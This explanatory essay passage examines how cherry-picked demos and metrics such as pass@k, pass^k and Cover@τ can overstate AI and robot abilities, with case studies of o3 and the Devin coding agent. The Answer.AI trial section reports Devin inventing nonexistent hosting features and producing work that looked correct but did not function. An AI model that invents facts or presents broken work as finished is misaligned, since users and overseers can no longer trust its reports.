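In August 2025, Boston Dynamics and the Toyota Research Institute released a video of the humanoid robot Atlas. According to Toyota (2025), a single AI model controls Atlas as it performs "a long, continuous sequence of complex tasks". As with the spliced essay, joining the best take of each step can make an unreliable robot look flawless, while an uncut sequence shows that the robot completed every step in one run. Researchers also close the lid of a box and move the box while Atlas works, so the robot is unlikely to be repeating a memorised sequence of movements.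 However, viewers cannot tell from a continuous take how many attempts came before it.

Labels can resolve some of these doubts. Barreiros and colleagues' project page for the Toyota institute's own table-top robots shows one robot coring and slicing an apple and another fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle wheel. The page labels both videos as autonomous evaluation runs played at normal speed. This resolves doubts about remote operation and playback speed, but a reader has to turn to the research paper for information about failed takes.

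### Counting every run

In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025) tested the institute's large behaviour models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot's arms. The team trained one on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations of many tasks to find out whether this broad training helped. They compared three systems: the broadly trained model, the same model after extra training on the task in question ("fine-tuned"), and a model trained only on that task.

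Each system made 50 real-world attempts at each task under each set of conditions. Operators arranged the objects to match a photograph of the starting position, then ran every system from that position in random order before moving to the next position. They didn't know which system was controlling the robot. This matters because they decided when a robot was stuck and the run should end, and could otherwise easily have given a system they favoured more time.

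The table gives results for two simple tasks, putting a kiwi fruit in the centre of a table and turning a mug the right way up. The 95% intervals use the Wilson formula. The last column gives the results for the same runs under the shorter time limit from the team's simulations.

| Task | System | Success rate, 50 runs | 95% interval | Rate with shorter limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiwi | Fine-tuned | 82% | 69% to 90% | 70% |
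| Kiwi | Trained on this task only | 44% | 31% to 58% | 20% |
| Kiwi | Broad training only | 20% | 11% to 33% | 4% |
| Mug | Fine-tuned | 88% | 76% to 94% | 50% |
| Mug | Trained on this task only | 84% | 71% to 92% | 46% |
| Mug | Broad training only | 56% | 42% to 69% | 28% |

On the kiwi task, the fine-tuned model was clearly better than the other two. On the mug task, it beat the single-task model by two successes in 50, which is well within the noise. The last column shows how much a success rate depends on the time budget. Several systems would have lost about half of their successes if the operators had ended the trials sooner, and a sped-up video would have hidden the waiting.

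A crew could have filmed a robot placing a kiwi correctly with any of the three systems. Even with the weakest, which succeeded in 20% of runs, a crew that filmed ten runs would have had an 89% chance of recording at least one success.

The apple and bicycle tasks were much harder. The apple task has 14 steps, from grasping the apple to putting the knife away, and a run can take three minutes. Barreiros and colleagues expected the low success rates they found on such tasks, so they also scored the share of steps each robot completed. On a third long task, setting a breakfast tray, the single-task model failed all 50 runs. Its true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, so a crew that kept filming could eventually record a success. The team shows pictures from successful runs but also reports how often runs failed.

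Fifty runs are far more than a video offers, but they still leave a lot of uncertainty. Barreiros and colleagues estimate that 50 runs usually give an interval 20 to 30 percentage points wide, and warn that many robotics papers may be measuring noise. They also trained each system only once, so the intervals don't account for luck in training. The team made nearly 2,700 real-world runs but based its results on 1,800, explaining that some runs came from earlier iterations of the work. The explanation is reasonable and the paper is open about it, but even a careful count depends on which runs researchers decide to include.

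The success rates also depend on the conditions the team chose. The team made the tasks hard, aiming for success about half the time, because systems are easiest to compare at that rate. The team says that absolute rates would rise or fall with different starting positions or a different number of demonstrations. Performance fell on most of the familiar tasks when the team changed the objects, the lighting or the robot station. The 82% is therefore this robot's success rate at placing kiwis on a familiar table and doesn't measure how well it does household chores.

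In April 2026 the team published *Data from: A careful examination of large behavior models for multitask dexterous manipulation* (2026), which gives the outcome of each run behind the paper's main comparisons, so anyone can recalculate the rates.

Organisers of a robot contest can count the entrants' successes and failures themselves. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge, robots controlled by the entrants' software attempted household tasks in simulation. Stanford's *Challenge Leaderboard* shows that the winning team fully completed 12.4% of attempts on held-out tests, which entrants could not use to tune their systems. The runner-up, a team from NVIDIA, beat the winner on the public tests, 14.4% to 11.2%, but scored 11.4% on the held-out ones. The held-out results are a better guide to what the systems could do, although NVIDIA's public score would have looked better in a press release.

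### The cherry-pick ratio and random samples

The AI researcher and improviser Kory Mathewson proposed that people who publish AI-generated work should state a cherry-pick ratio, which compares the number of outputs they show with the number they generated. OpenAI's unicorn story would have a ratio of 1 to 10, and the eight GPT-2 samples together would have a ratio of 8 to 70. The ratio is easy to record and fits in a caption. Readers can also use it to estimate how much work they would need to do to get something similar, which prospective users often want to know.

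A cherry-pick ratio doesn't measure a success rate, because it leaves out how many of the unshown outputs were good, whereas pass@k requires a count of correct attempts. The ratio also depends on the judge's taste, and people can improve it by showing prompts that happened to work the first time. It also doesn't account for readers who share only the best results.

The ratio also doesn't account for editing or staging. The Guardian's essay combined parts of several outputs, so "1 to 8" would wrongly suggest that the newspaper had chosen one of eight essays and published it whole. Google could have published an exact ratio for the Gemini video without revealing that the model received no spoken input.

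An older remedy is for researchers to print outputs drawn at random. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow et al., 2014), which introduced a method of generating images, stated below its sample pictures that these were "fair random draws, not cherry-picked". Beside some of them it showed the most similar image in the training data, so readers could check that the system hadn't copied it. The paper that introduced GPT-3 in 2020 included four uncurated attempts at a poem in the style of Wallace Stevens.

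Random samples show what a user will typically get, including the usual mistakes, and let readers roughly estimate the success rate if they agree on what counts as success. They often miss rare successes. If a model writes an outstanding poem once in a hundred attempts, 20 random poems will include no outstanding one about 82% of the time. A mathematician with a proof checker cares about such rare successes and would learn little from 20 average attempts.

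The draws are also random only for the prompts and settings that the researchers chose. OpenAI's GPT-2 samples, for instance, used a setting that stops the model from picking unlikely words, which tends to make the text more coherent. Readers also have to trust that the researchers drew only one batch. If half of a model's outputs are good, a random batch of eight will contain at least six good ones about 14% of the time. A team that draws ten batches has a 79% chance of getting at least one that good, and every output in it will still be a random draw. Researchers can prevent this by fixing the prompts and the random seed in advance, or by letting outsiders run the model.

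## Repeated attempts at programming problems

A programmer can run every program a model writes through unit tests and keep the first one that passes. That makes rare successes easy to find, whereas someone looking for one outstanding poem in a hundred has to read them all. Researchers who test models on programming problems have also counted attempts more carefully than film crews or newspapers do. Their usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct.

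### Estimating pass@k from a batch of outputs

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used pass@k to test Codex, an early OpenAI model trained on public code. They wrote the test set, HumanEval, by hand so that the solutions wouldn't already be in the training data. It has 164 short Python problems, each with about eight unit tests.

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to make k attempts at each problem and count the problems with at least one success, but the result varies a lot from one batch to the next. Chen and colleagues instead generated $n = 200$ outputs per problem, counted the $c$ correct ones, and averaged this estimate over the problems:

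$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The estimated chance that at least one of $k$ outputs is correct is one minus the share of possible groups of $k$ outputs that contain only failures. Suppose a model produces 10 outputs, 3 of them correct, and $k$ is 5. Of the 252 possible groups of five, 21 contain only failures, so the estimate is $1-21/252$, or about 92%.

Putting the observed success rate straight into $1-(1-p)^k$, which here gives $1-0.7^5$, or 83%, underestimates pass@k on average. For example, a model with a 50% success rate has a true pass@2 of 75%. If it makes two attempts, both fail a quarter of the time, and the formula gives 0%. Half the time one succeeds and the formula gives 75%, and in the remaining quarter both succeed and it gives 100%. The average is 62.5%. The proper estimator gives 0%, 100% and 100% in those three cases, which averages to 75%.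 The formula is too low because it in effect draws from the recorded outputs with replacement, so it can draw the same failure twice, while a real second attempt would produce a new output.

The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems in one attempt, 46.8% in ten and 72.3% in 100 (the paper's abstract gives 70.2% for the last figure). The problems varied widely in difficulty. If they had all been equally hard, a model with a 28.8% success rate per attempt would have solved about 97% of them within ten attempts. Chen and colleagues print three examples, which Codex solved in 90%, 17% and 0.5% of attempts. A hundred attempts would almost certainly solve the first two, but would solve the third only about 39% of the time. Current models solve nearly all of HumanEval at the first attempt, but researchers still measure the share of problems solved within a given number of attempts.

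### How coverage grows with the number of attempts

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) made up to 10,000 attempts per problem. They call the share of problems that at least one attempt solves "coverage", which is the same measure as pass@k.

"Large Language Monkeys" reports results on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real problem reports from software projects. For each report, the model has to edit the project's code so that the unit tests pass. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a cheap model, solved 15.9% of the problems in one attempt and 56% when given 250 attempts at each. The best system at the time solved 43% in one attempt.

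Brown and colleagues found that coverage $c$ often follows a simple curve,

$$c \approx \exp(a k^b),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are negative numbers fitted to the data. A curve through the two DeepSeek figures has $b \approx -0.21$ and predicts 27% coverage after five attempts. The measured figure was 29.6%, so even this crude fit works fairly well. The growth is slow because each round of attempts leaves harder problems behind. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on a set of contest problems after 10,000 attempts, which is a gain of more than 300 times. With equally hard problems, it would have reached about 86%.

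Extra attempts can also be cheaper than a better model. Five DeepSeek attempts per report cost $10.80 for the whole set, while single attempts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and solved slightly fewer reports (26.7%). At the same price per attempt, 250 DeepSeek attempts would cost about $1.80 per report. A developer with good tests might well prefer repeated attempts with DeepSeek, although it was clearly the weaker model on a single attempt.

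### Having a correct program and being able to pick it

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k outputs is right, even if nobody could tell which one. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score a model would get if an oracle that already knew the unit tests picked its best output. They also measured performance without the oracle, using a version of Codex with extra training on programming problems.

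| How the output is chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| A single attempt | 37.7% |
| From 100 outputs, the one to which the model gives the highest average probability per token | 44.5% |
| From 100 outputs, one that passes the tests used for grading | 77.5% |

Most of the gain from 100 attempts therefore depended on knowing the tests. But even a few tests can help a lot. Contest problems usually come with sample inputs and outputs, and Chen and colleagues used these to filter programs written for a harder set of problems called APPS. They generated 1,000 programs for each problem, kept those that passed three sample tests, and graded one of those. This solved 22.8% of the easiest group of problems, compared with 4.1% for a single unfiltered program and 20.2% for 100 unfiltered programs.

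Google DeepMind's AlphaCode used the same idea on a much larger scale. As Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) describe in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, the system generated up to a million programs for a contest problem and threw away the roughly 99% that failed the sample tests. It then grouped the remaining programs by their outputs on further inputs, since programs that always give the same outputs are probably variations on one solution. It submitted at most ten programs from different groups, and solved 34.2% of problems it hadn't seen in training. In simulated contests, it ranked on average in the top 54.3% of entrants.

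AlphaCode made either ten attempts at a problem or a million, depending on whether the filter counts as part of the system. If it does, the sampling is part of producing the submissions, and 34.2% is a fair success rate for a system that can draw a huge number of samples and submit ten answers. That rate is a poor guide to how often a single program from the underlying model works. Li and colleagues made the distinction easy to see by writing their scores as 10@k, for ten submissions chosen from k samples.

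Incorrect programs can also pass unit tests. Li and colleagues estimated that in earlier sets of contest problems, 30% to 60% of the programs that passed were incorrect, and they added tests until the figure fell to 4%. At the earlier error rates, a reported score of 5% would have meant a true score of 2% to 3.5%. These errors come from incomplete tests rather than random guessing, since a program that handles ordinary inputs but fails on unusual ones will pass any set of tests that lacks the unusual ones.

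Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had unreliable tests, so the same program could pass on one run and fail on the next. Repeated attempts give faulty programs more chances to pass by luck, but the results were similar without these problems. They also found that the tests for 35 of 122 contest problems rejected solutions that the dataset listed as correct.

Many tasks have no tests. A common substitute is majority voting, where the system gives its most frequent answer. This works when the right answer is the most common one, and otherwise more attempts don't help. If a model gives the right answer 5% of the time and one wrong answer 20% of the time, 10,000 attempts will only make the vote more likely to be wrong.

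Brown and colleagues tested repeated attempts on school competition mathematics with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model. As attempts per problem increased from 100 to 10,000, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The best of three methods for picking an answer (majority voting and two that used a second model to score the outputs) improved from 40.5% to 41.4%. A headline that the model solves 98% of the problems would be true of its coverage, but a student using the best of these methods without the answer key would get about 41% right.

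### Whether training adds ability or makes it more reliable

Developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to make models better at programming and mathematics. The model tries many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful outputs more likely. Yue and colleagues used pass@k to test whether such training lets a model solve anything it couldn't solve before.

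In one study, trained models solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. At 128 attempts on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version. The pattern was the same on programming problems.

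Suppose, for example, that a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 1%, and training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero. The average success rate rises from 5.5% to 45%. But after 500 attempts at each problem, the base model will very probably have solved both, and the trained model only one. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training makes a model's existing solutions more reliable, but adds no new ones and loses some.

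Critics replied that the base models might be guessing. On the AIME, an American school competition that researchers often use for these tests, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt as correct only if the reasoning was also sound. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024.

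Their result depends on a language model to judge the reasoning, because there was too much to read by hand. They had it check each solution several times and reviewed some of the hardest cases themselves, but it might still rate a trained model's solutions higher because they are written more tidily. The trained model's advantage was much less clear on two easier sets, and it showed no improvement on Minerva.

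Dragoi and colleagues raise the required success rate instead of checking the model's reasoning. Their measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. On five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems, a base model solved 14.9% of them at least a fifth of the time, and 1.1% at least four fifths of the time. After one common form of reinforcement learning, the figures were 22.7% and 12.0%. They also proved that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all τ, with weights that give a mean τ of $1/(k+1)$. At k = 100, pass@k therefore depends mostly on how many problems the model solves at least about 1% of the time.

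Guessing is a poor explanation for the programming results, since a random program almost never passes a good set of tests. Brown and colleagues found that Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of competition mathematics problems in one attempt and 57% in 10,000, yet no Pythia model of any size solved a single programming contest problem in 10,000 attempts. They suspect that the Pythia models had seen too little code, but lucky guesses at short numerical answers in mathematics would also produce this contrast. The programming results don't all agree, however. Wen and colleagues cite another group whose trained model kept its lead over the base model on a recent programming benchmark.

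In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model stopped solving a larger number of other problems. When they trained the model only on problems it had just failed eight times in a row, its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. They argue that a fall in the total number of solvable problems can hide real gains. But a model with a 0.5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail all 256 attempts about 28% of the time, so some of the gains may be on problems the base model could already solve, but only rarely.

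*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) attributes the losses to how rarely correct solutions to some problems turn up during training. Training usually makes about eight attempts at a problem before each update. If the model solves the problem 1% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 92% of cases, and nothing reinforces the correct solution. Meanwhile, updates from other problems change the model and can make that solution even rarer. Zhou's experiments fit this account, with losses concentrated on problems that the base model solved in under 10% of attempts.

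*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, calls the debate unresolved. In programming, base models' rare successes look mostly like real ability. In mathematics with short answers, an unknown share of these successes is luck, and pass@k at k = 1,024 can't separate luck from ability. Everyone agrees that the trained model is better on a single attempt, so the dispute doesn't matter to a user who will make only one.

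### OpenAI's o3 announcement

In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model that could use a lot of computation on a single question. One of its headline results was on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reported that o3 scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024.

These figures are better read as one system's success rates with 6 and 1,024 samples than as pass@6 and pass@1,024. The system had to submit answers without knowing which samples were right, so the scores also reflect how well it chose among them. Using about 170 times as many samples cut the failure rate roughly in half, from 24.3% to 12.5%. The higher score alone would not have shown how many samples it required.

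OpenAI also announced a score of about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with unpublished answers. Earlier systems had scored around 2%. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI, the research group that built FrontierMath, tested the model and got about 10%.

The released models also did worse on ARC-AGI. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate* that the best stable score the ARC team could get was 56%, from a version called o3-medium. On the high setting, the model returned results for fewer than half of the puzzles, and the tests used up a budget of more than $50,000. Marcus concludes that nobody should take the company's video presentations seriously until outsiders have checked them.

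He is right that customers couldn't get the December results from the product, but that doesn't make the score false. ARC Prize ran the test on its own hidden puzzles, and it later said that the released o3 was a different model that used less computation. As with Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, the score was evidence about a system the public couldn't use.

The FrontierMath gap is harder to interpret because the two tests differed in budget and partly in the problems they used. Marcus points to a similar gap for the smaller o3-mini, which scored 32% in OpenAI's test, where it had a programming tool, and 11% in Epoch's. He also complains that OpenAI didn't disclose that it had access to FrontierMath data its competitors lacked. That problem is separate from repeated attempts, and publishing the number of samples wouldn't have revealed it.

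### The probability of succeeding every time

A company that lets an AI agent issue refunds can't run it ten times on each customer and keep the best result. For such uses, τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which agents deal with simulated customers, introduced pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, pass^k is $p^k$.

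| Success rate per attempt | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 10.7% |
| 95% | over 99.9% | 59.9% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 90.4% |

All four systems in the table look perfect by pass@10, but the first would almost never serve ten customers without a mistake. The two measures also distinguish the two imaginary models that Dragoi and colleagues compare. The model with a 50% chance of solving each problem has the scores in the top row, while the model that always solves the same half of the problems scores 50% on both.

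The estimator for pass^k has the same form as the one for pass@k. With $c$ successes in $n$ attempts, it is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

the share of groups of $k$ outputs in which every output is correct. *AgentWorld* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, applies it to an agent with eight successes in ten attempts and gets a pass^8 of 2.2%, which it describes as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. That reading is too precise. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, the chance is $0.8^8$, or 16.8%. The estimator is right on average, but with only ten attempts it jumps around wildly. Nine successes would have given 20%, and ten would have given 100%. Anyone who wants a useful estimate of pass^8 needs many more than ten attempts.

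Researchers still find large gaps in consistency among recent agents. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave 13 agents three attempts at each of a set of data-analysis tasks and required every decision in a task to be correct. In one of its three groups of tasks, 11 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and the best, GPT-5.6-luna, reached 11.1%. An agent that always fails and one that succeeds two times out of three would both have a pass^3 of zero, so the paper also reports pass@3. In another group, GPT-6-astra had the same score on both measures, which means that it solved each task either on all three attempts or on none.

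*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction by sorting tasks into those an agent solves every time, sometimes or never. This is probably the easiest version for a general reader to understand, and the number of tasks solved only sometimes shows how many could yield a lucky demonstration.

### Proposed replacements for pass@k

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) argues that pass@k gives unstable rankings when attempts are few. It proposes using a Bayesian estimate of the average success rate instead, with an interval around it. For a problem with $c$ successes in $n$ attempts, the estimate under the paper's default assumptions is $(c+1)/(n+2)$, so eight out of ten becomes 75%. The paper proposes declaring one model better than another only when their intervals don't overlap. This rule is cautious, since intervals can overlap slightly even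 when the difference is fairly well established.

In a test with 11 models and up to 80 attempts per question, rankings by the Bayesian estimate settled after about 44 attempts on one mathematics competition and 27 on another, while rankings by pass@k took about 70 and 49. Part of this advantage is built into the comparison, which uses the ranking by average success rate over all 80 attempts as the correct one. The Bayesian estimate ranks models in the same order as the average success rate. Pass@k measures something else, so it may never agree with that ranking, however many attempts researchers make. The Bayesian estimate is a better measure of how often a model succeeds, but it doesn't replace pass@k for someone with a verifier and money for a thousand attempts.

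Other researchers want to keep several measures. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes G-Pass@k, a family of measures that give the probability that at least a chosen share of k attempts succeed. Requiring one success gives pass@k, and requiring all k gives pass^k.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a profile of twelve measures, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. To measure robustness, for example, they reword the instructions or make a tool fail and see how much the success rate drops. Their measure of whether outcomes are consistent is the average over tasks of

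$$(2\hat p-1)^2,$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of successful runs on a task. It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that fails everything gets a perfect score, so the measure is useful only beside the success rate. Across 15 models released over two years, Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

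They also combine most of their measures into one score, but leave safety out because an average could hide a rare disaster. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) keeps every measure separate. It also recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin, which stops a tester from choosing the standard after seeing which one the agent meets.

### What a pass@k score leaves out

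Publishing a pass@k score with the number of attempts removes the main ambiguity in a single chosen success. If the developer also publishes the number of successes on each problem, anyone can calculate pass^k, Cover@τ or a Bayesian interval.

The reported number of attempts normally leaves out those made while the developer was choosing a prompt and settings. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good prompts, once each on HumanEval's 164 problems, and the true success rate is 30%. Chance alone could put the best of the 20 scores up to about 7 percentage points above that rate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues disclosed that they chose settings by their results. For GPT-Neo, a rival model, they reported the best result from three values of the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8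 for 100 attempts, so a user who keeps to one temperature can't get the best score for both.

The choice of benchmark can matter far more than the prompt. With one attempt per problem (pass@1), the same Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval, 4.1% of the introductory problems in APPS, and 0.02% of the competition problems in APPS. A developer who published only the HumanEval score would have omitted no attempts on that benchmark, but would still have given readers far too high an opinion of Codex's programming ability.

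Pass@k also counts every attempt equally, whatever it costs. On SWE-bench Lite, one attempt was a whole session of reading and editing files, which cost less than a cent with DeepSeek and 17 cents with Claude. A system can also generate a thousand samples within one attempt, as o3 did on ARC-AGI. Its developer could then truthfully report a pass@1 score that a customer with an ordinary budget would not reach.

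## Devin and other software agents tested by outsiders

A software agent is a language model running in a loop: it reads files, runs commands, looks at the results and picks the next step until it finishes or runs out of time. On 12 March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced Devin, which it advertised as "the first AI software engineer". Cognition published videos of Devin completing tasks, along with a score on SWE-bench. Programmers soon discredited the best-known video, but the score has held up much better.

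### The job on Upwork

Wu (2024) presented seven demonstrations in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, including Devin building a small website and fixing a bug in an algebra program. The seventh demonstration used a job from Upwork, a site where people hire freelancers. In the video, Devin writes and debugs code to run a computer vision model, then compiles a report. Scott Wu, Cognition's chief executive, wrote that the company had tried Devin on real Upwork jobs and "it could do those too". Tangermann writes in *The “First AI Software Engineer” Is Bungling the Vast Majority of Tasks* that Cognition also claimed Devin could "make money taking on messy tasks" on Upwork.

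In April 2024 Carl Brown, a software engineer with a YouTube channel called Internet of Bugs, compared Cognition's film of Devin with the job listing. 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* reports what he and others found. The client already had a repository, or shared project folder, containing the models, and wanted detailed instructions for running them on a rented Amazon server. Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence of the listing, which didn't mention the instructions, and told it to figure the job out. Devin produced code and a report, and the client later made his own video about what Devin got wrong.

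Devin also appeared to find and fix a bug in the client's repository, but Devin had created the faulty file itself. The work took Devin many hours, while Brown did what the client had asked for in about 30 minutes.

The video shows "road damage" in Upwork's search box, which suggests that Cognition searched for a particular kind of job. If Devin completed Upwork jobs as often as it solved SWE-bench problems, about 14% of the time, a team that tried ten jobs would have a 78% chance of at least one success to film. But the larger fault, as with Google's Gemini video, was how the company presented the task, since Devin hadn't done what the client wanted.

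Brown called Devin's work "kind of impressive" but said the company's claim that viewers could watch Devin get paid was "just a lie". Cognition's team replied publicly to clarify the demonstration, according to Turing Post. A week before the criticism spread, the developer Shawn Wang, who later joined Cognition, had told people to ignore anyone who hadn't used Devin. He had published an app with its help and thought Devin was the best coding agent he had seen, though slow, expensive and bad at design.

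### 79 problems out of 570

Three days after the launch, Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) gave the full count behind the benchmark score. Cognition drew 570 of the 2,294 problem reports in the complete SWE-bench at random and gave Devin up to 45 minutes on each. Devin solved 79, or 13.86%. The Wilson interval is 11% to 17%, so a lucky draw of problems can't explain Devin's lead over the previous best of 4.80%.

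The earlier systems were language models that could not run the edits they wrote, although for the 4.80% result the testers had told the model which files to change. Devin had to find the files but could run its code and correct mistakes, and 72% of its successes took more than ten minutes. The comparison therefore shows the advantage of a whole agent over a language model alone, but is weak evidence of whether Cognition had a better model.

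Cognition also published Devin's edits and described some failures. In one, Devin had to add an option to every dataset in a project but missed two. The company checked the successful runs for copying, since an agent with internet access might look up the published fix. It acknowledged that Devin's underlying models and the competing models had probably been trained on code from these projects.

A customer who ignored the videos and read this report would have expected Devin to fail on about six out of seven problems of this kind.

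### Answer.AI's twenty tasks

Cognition opened Devin to the public in December 2024, at $500 a month for a team. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) describe a trial at Answer.AI, a research lab whose staff regularly try out programming tools. They gave Devin 20 tasks from their own work and listed every outcome.

| Kind of task | Successes | Unclear | Failures |
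|---|---|---|---|
| Create a new project | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Research a question | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Analyse existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Modify an existing project | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 14 |

Devin often wrote far more code than a task needed, and the team gave up on repairing it. One tester spent several hours on Devin's version of a feature, then wrote the feature without Devin in about 90 minutes. In another task, Devin spent more than a day trying to set up several applications in a way the hosting service didn't support, and made up features that would have allowed it.

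Some failures looked like successes. Devin made a colour theme for a web page, and the page looked fine until a tester tried to change the theme and found that it had no effect, since the colours came from the default settings. A short video of the page would have made a convincing demonstration.

Devin succeeded at three of 20 tasks, which gives an estimated success rate of 15% and a Wilson interval of 5–36%. Counting the three unclear results as successes raises the estimate to 30% and the interval to 15–52%. Stricter grading could lower the estimate, since the testers counted some research on a chat bot as a success because it was useful, although the code in it wasn't fully correct. The trial is good evidence that Devin failed most tasks of this kind, but it can't distinguish an agent that succeeds one time in ten from one that succeeds one time in three.

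The testers don't seem to have picked tasks to embarrass Devin. Their first two attempts worked, so they tried it on more of their work. Only one of the next 18 tasks succeeded, much as a fund bought after two good years can go on to do badly.

Their choice of tasks was still unusual. Six of the 14 failures involved nbdev or FastHTML, programming tools that Answer.AI's staff use heavily but many programmers have never used. Husain and colleagues gave Devin plenty of documentation for their internal tools, but it still struggled. Without those six tasks, the count is three successes in 14, or 21%, with an interval from 8% to 48%. (Removing tasks after seeing that they failed is itself selection, so this only checks how much those tasks matter.) The trial may somewhat understate how well Devin would do at a company that uses more common tools.

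*Testing Devin* (2024) describes a similar test run that month by an engineer at Liquid AI. Devin fully completed one of ten tasks and partly completed another, at a total cost of $212. If the two trials measured the same thing, their combined result would be four successes in 30, with an interval of 5% to 30% for the success rate.

Disappointed customers may be more likely than satisfied ones to publish such trials. Press coverage can also make one trial look like several. Tangermann notes that The Register was the first news outlet to spot Answer.AI's results, and Turing Post attributes the 15% figure to a "Register review". All these articles report on the same 20 tasks. Other accounts from Cognition's customers are selected for success. Turing Post cites the bank Nubank, which reported that Devin made its engineers 8 to 12 times as efficient on one large rewrite.

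### Retesting a product that keeps changing

When outsiders choose new tasks for an agent, their test is like checking whether a fund's past performance persists. The new tasks remove the luck behind the demonstration and any advantage from a task that happened to suit the agent.

An agent can change more between the two tests than a fund usually does. Nine months passed between Devin's launch and its public release, and Cognition announced a set of improvements in June 2024. Cognition's *A review of OpenAI’s o1 and how we evaluate coding agents* describes replacing one OpenAI model with another in parts of a test version of Devin. The modified version, still called Devin, scored significantly higher on an internal benchmark.

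If updates mostly help, a later failure is evidence against the original demonstration, because the March version would probably have failed too. A later success is much weaker evidence about the March version, since the updates may have caused it. Even a later failure is uncertain evidence, because a released product can be weaker than the version its maker demonstrated, as o3 was.

Answer.AI could have learned more about the launch by also giving Devin one of Cognition's demonstration tasks. If Devin had completed that task but failed most of the new ones, the likely explanation would be that Cognition had filmed tasks that suited Devin. If Devin had failed the old task too, a lucky run in the demonstration or a change in the product would be more likely.

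The trial also had no consistent baseline. The testers sometimes finished a task by hand or with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, but they didn't give every task to both Devin and Cursor. Their results show how often Devin succeeded, but not how much of its failure rate was due to the difficulty of the tasks.

### Sixteen agents write a compiler

In February 2026 Anthropic published a much larger demonstration. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. The compiler could build a working Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor.

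The project took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000 in computing charges, and it produced 100,000 lines of code. All the sessions added to the same code, so the project counts as one attempt with a very large budget, not as 2,000 attempts from which Nicholas Carlini, the Anthropic researcher who ran it, chose the best.

Carlini had used the same project to test earlier Claude models, so he didn't pick the task because Opus 4.6 had done well on it. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile large real-world projects. Some of the later improvement may have come from Carlini's testing software, which he kept refining.

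Each agent copied the shared code, reserved a task by writing a small text file, did the work and merged its changes. When a session ended, the software started a new one automatically. Carlini didn't direct the sessions, but he specified parts of the design, gave some agents special jobs such as removing duplicate code, and wrote new tests when he saw the agents making mistakes. He says most of his effort went into the environment the agents worked in, and the $20,000 doesn't include his time. InfoQ's headline, *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026), describes his involvement fairly.

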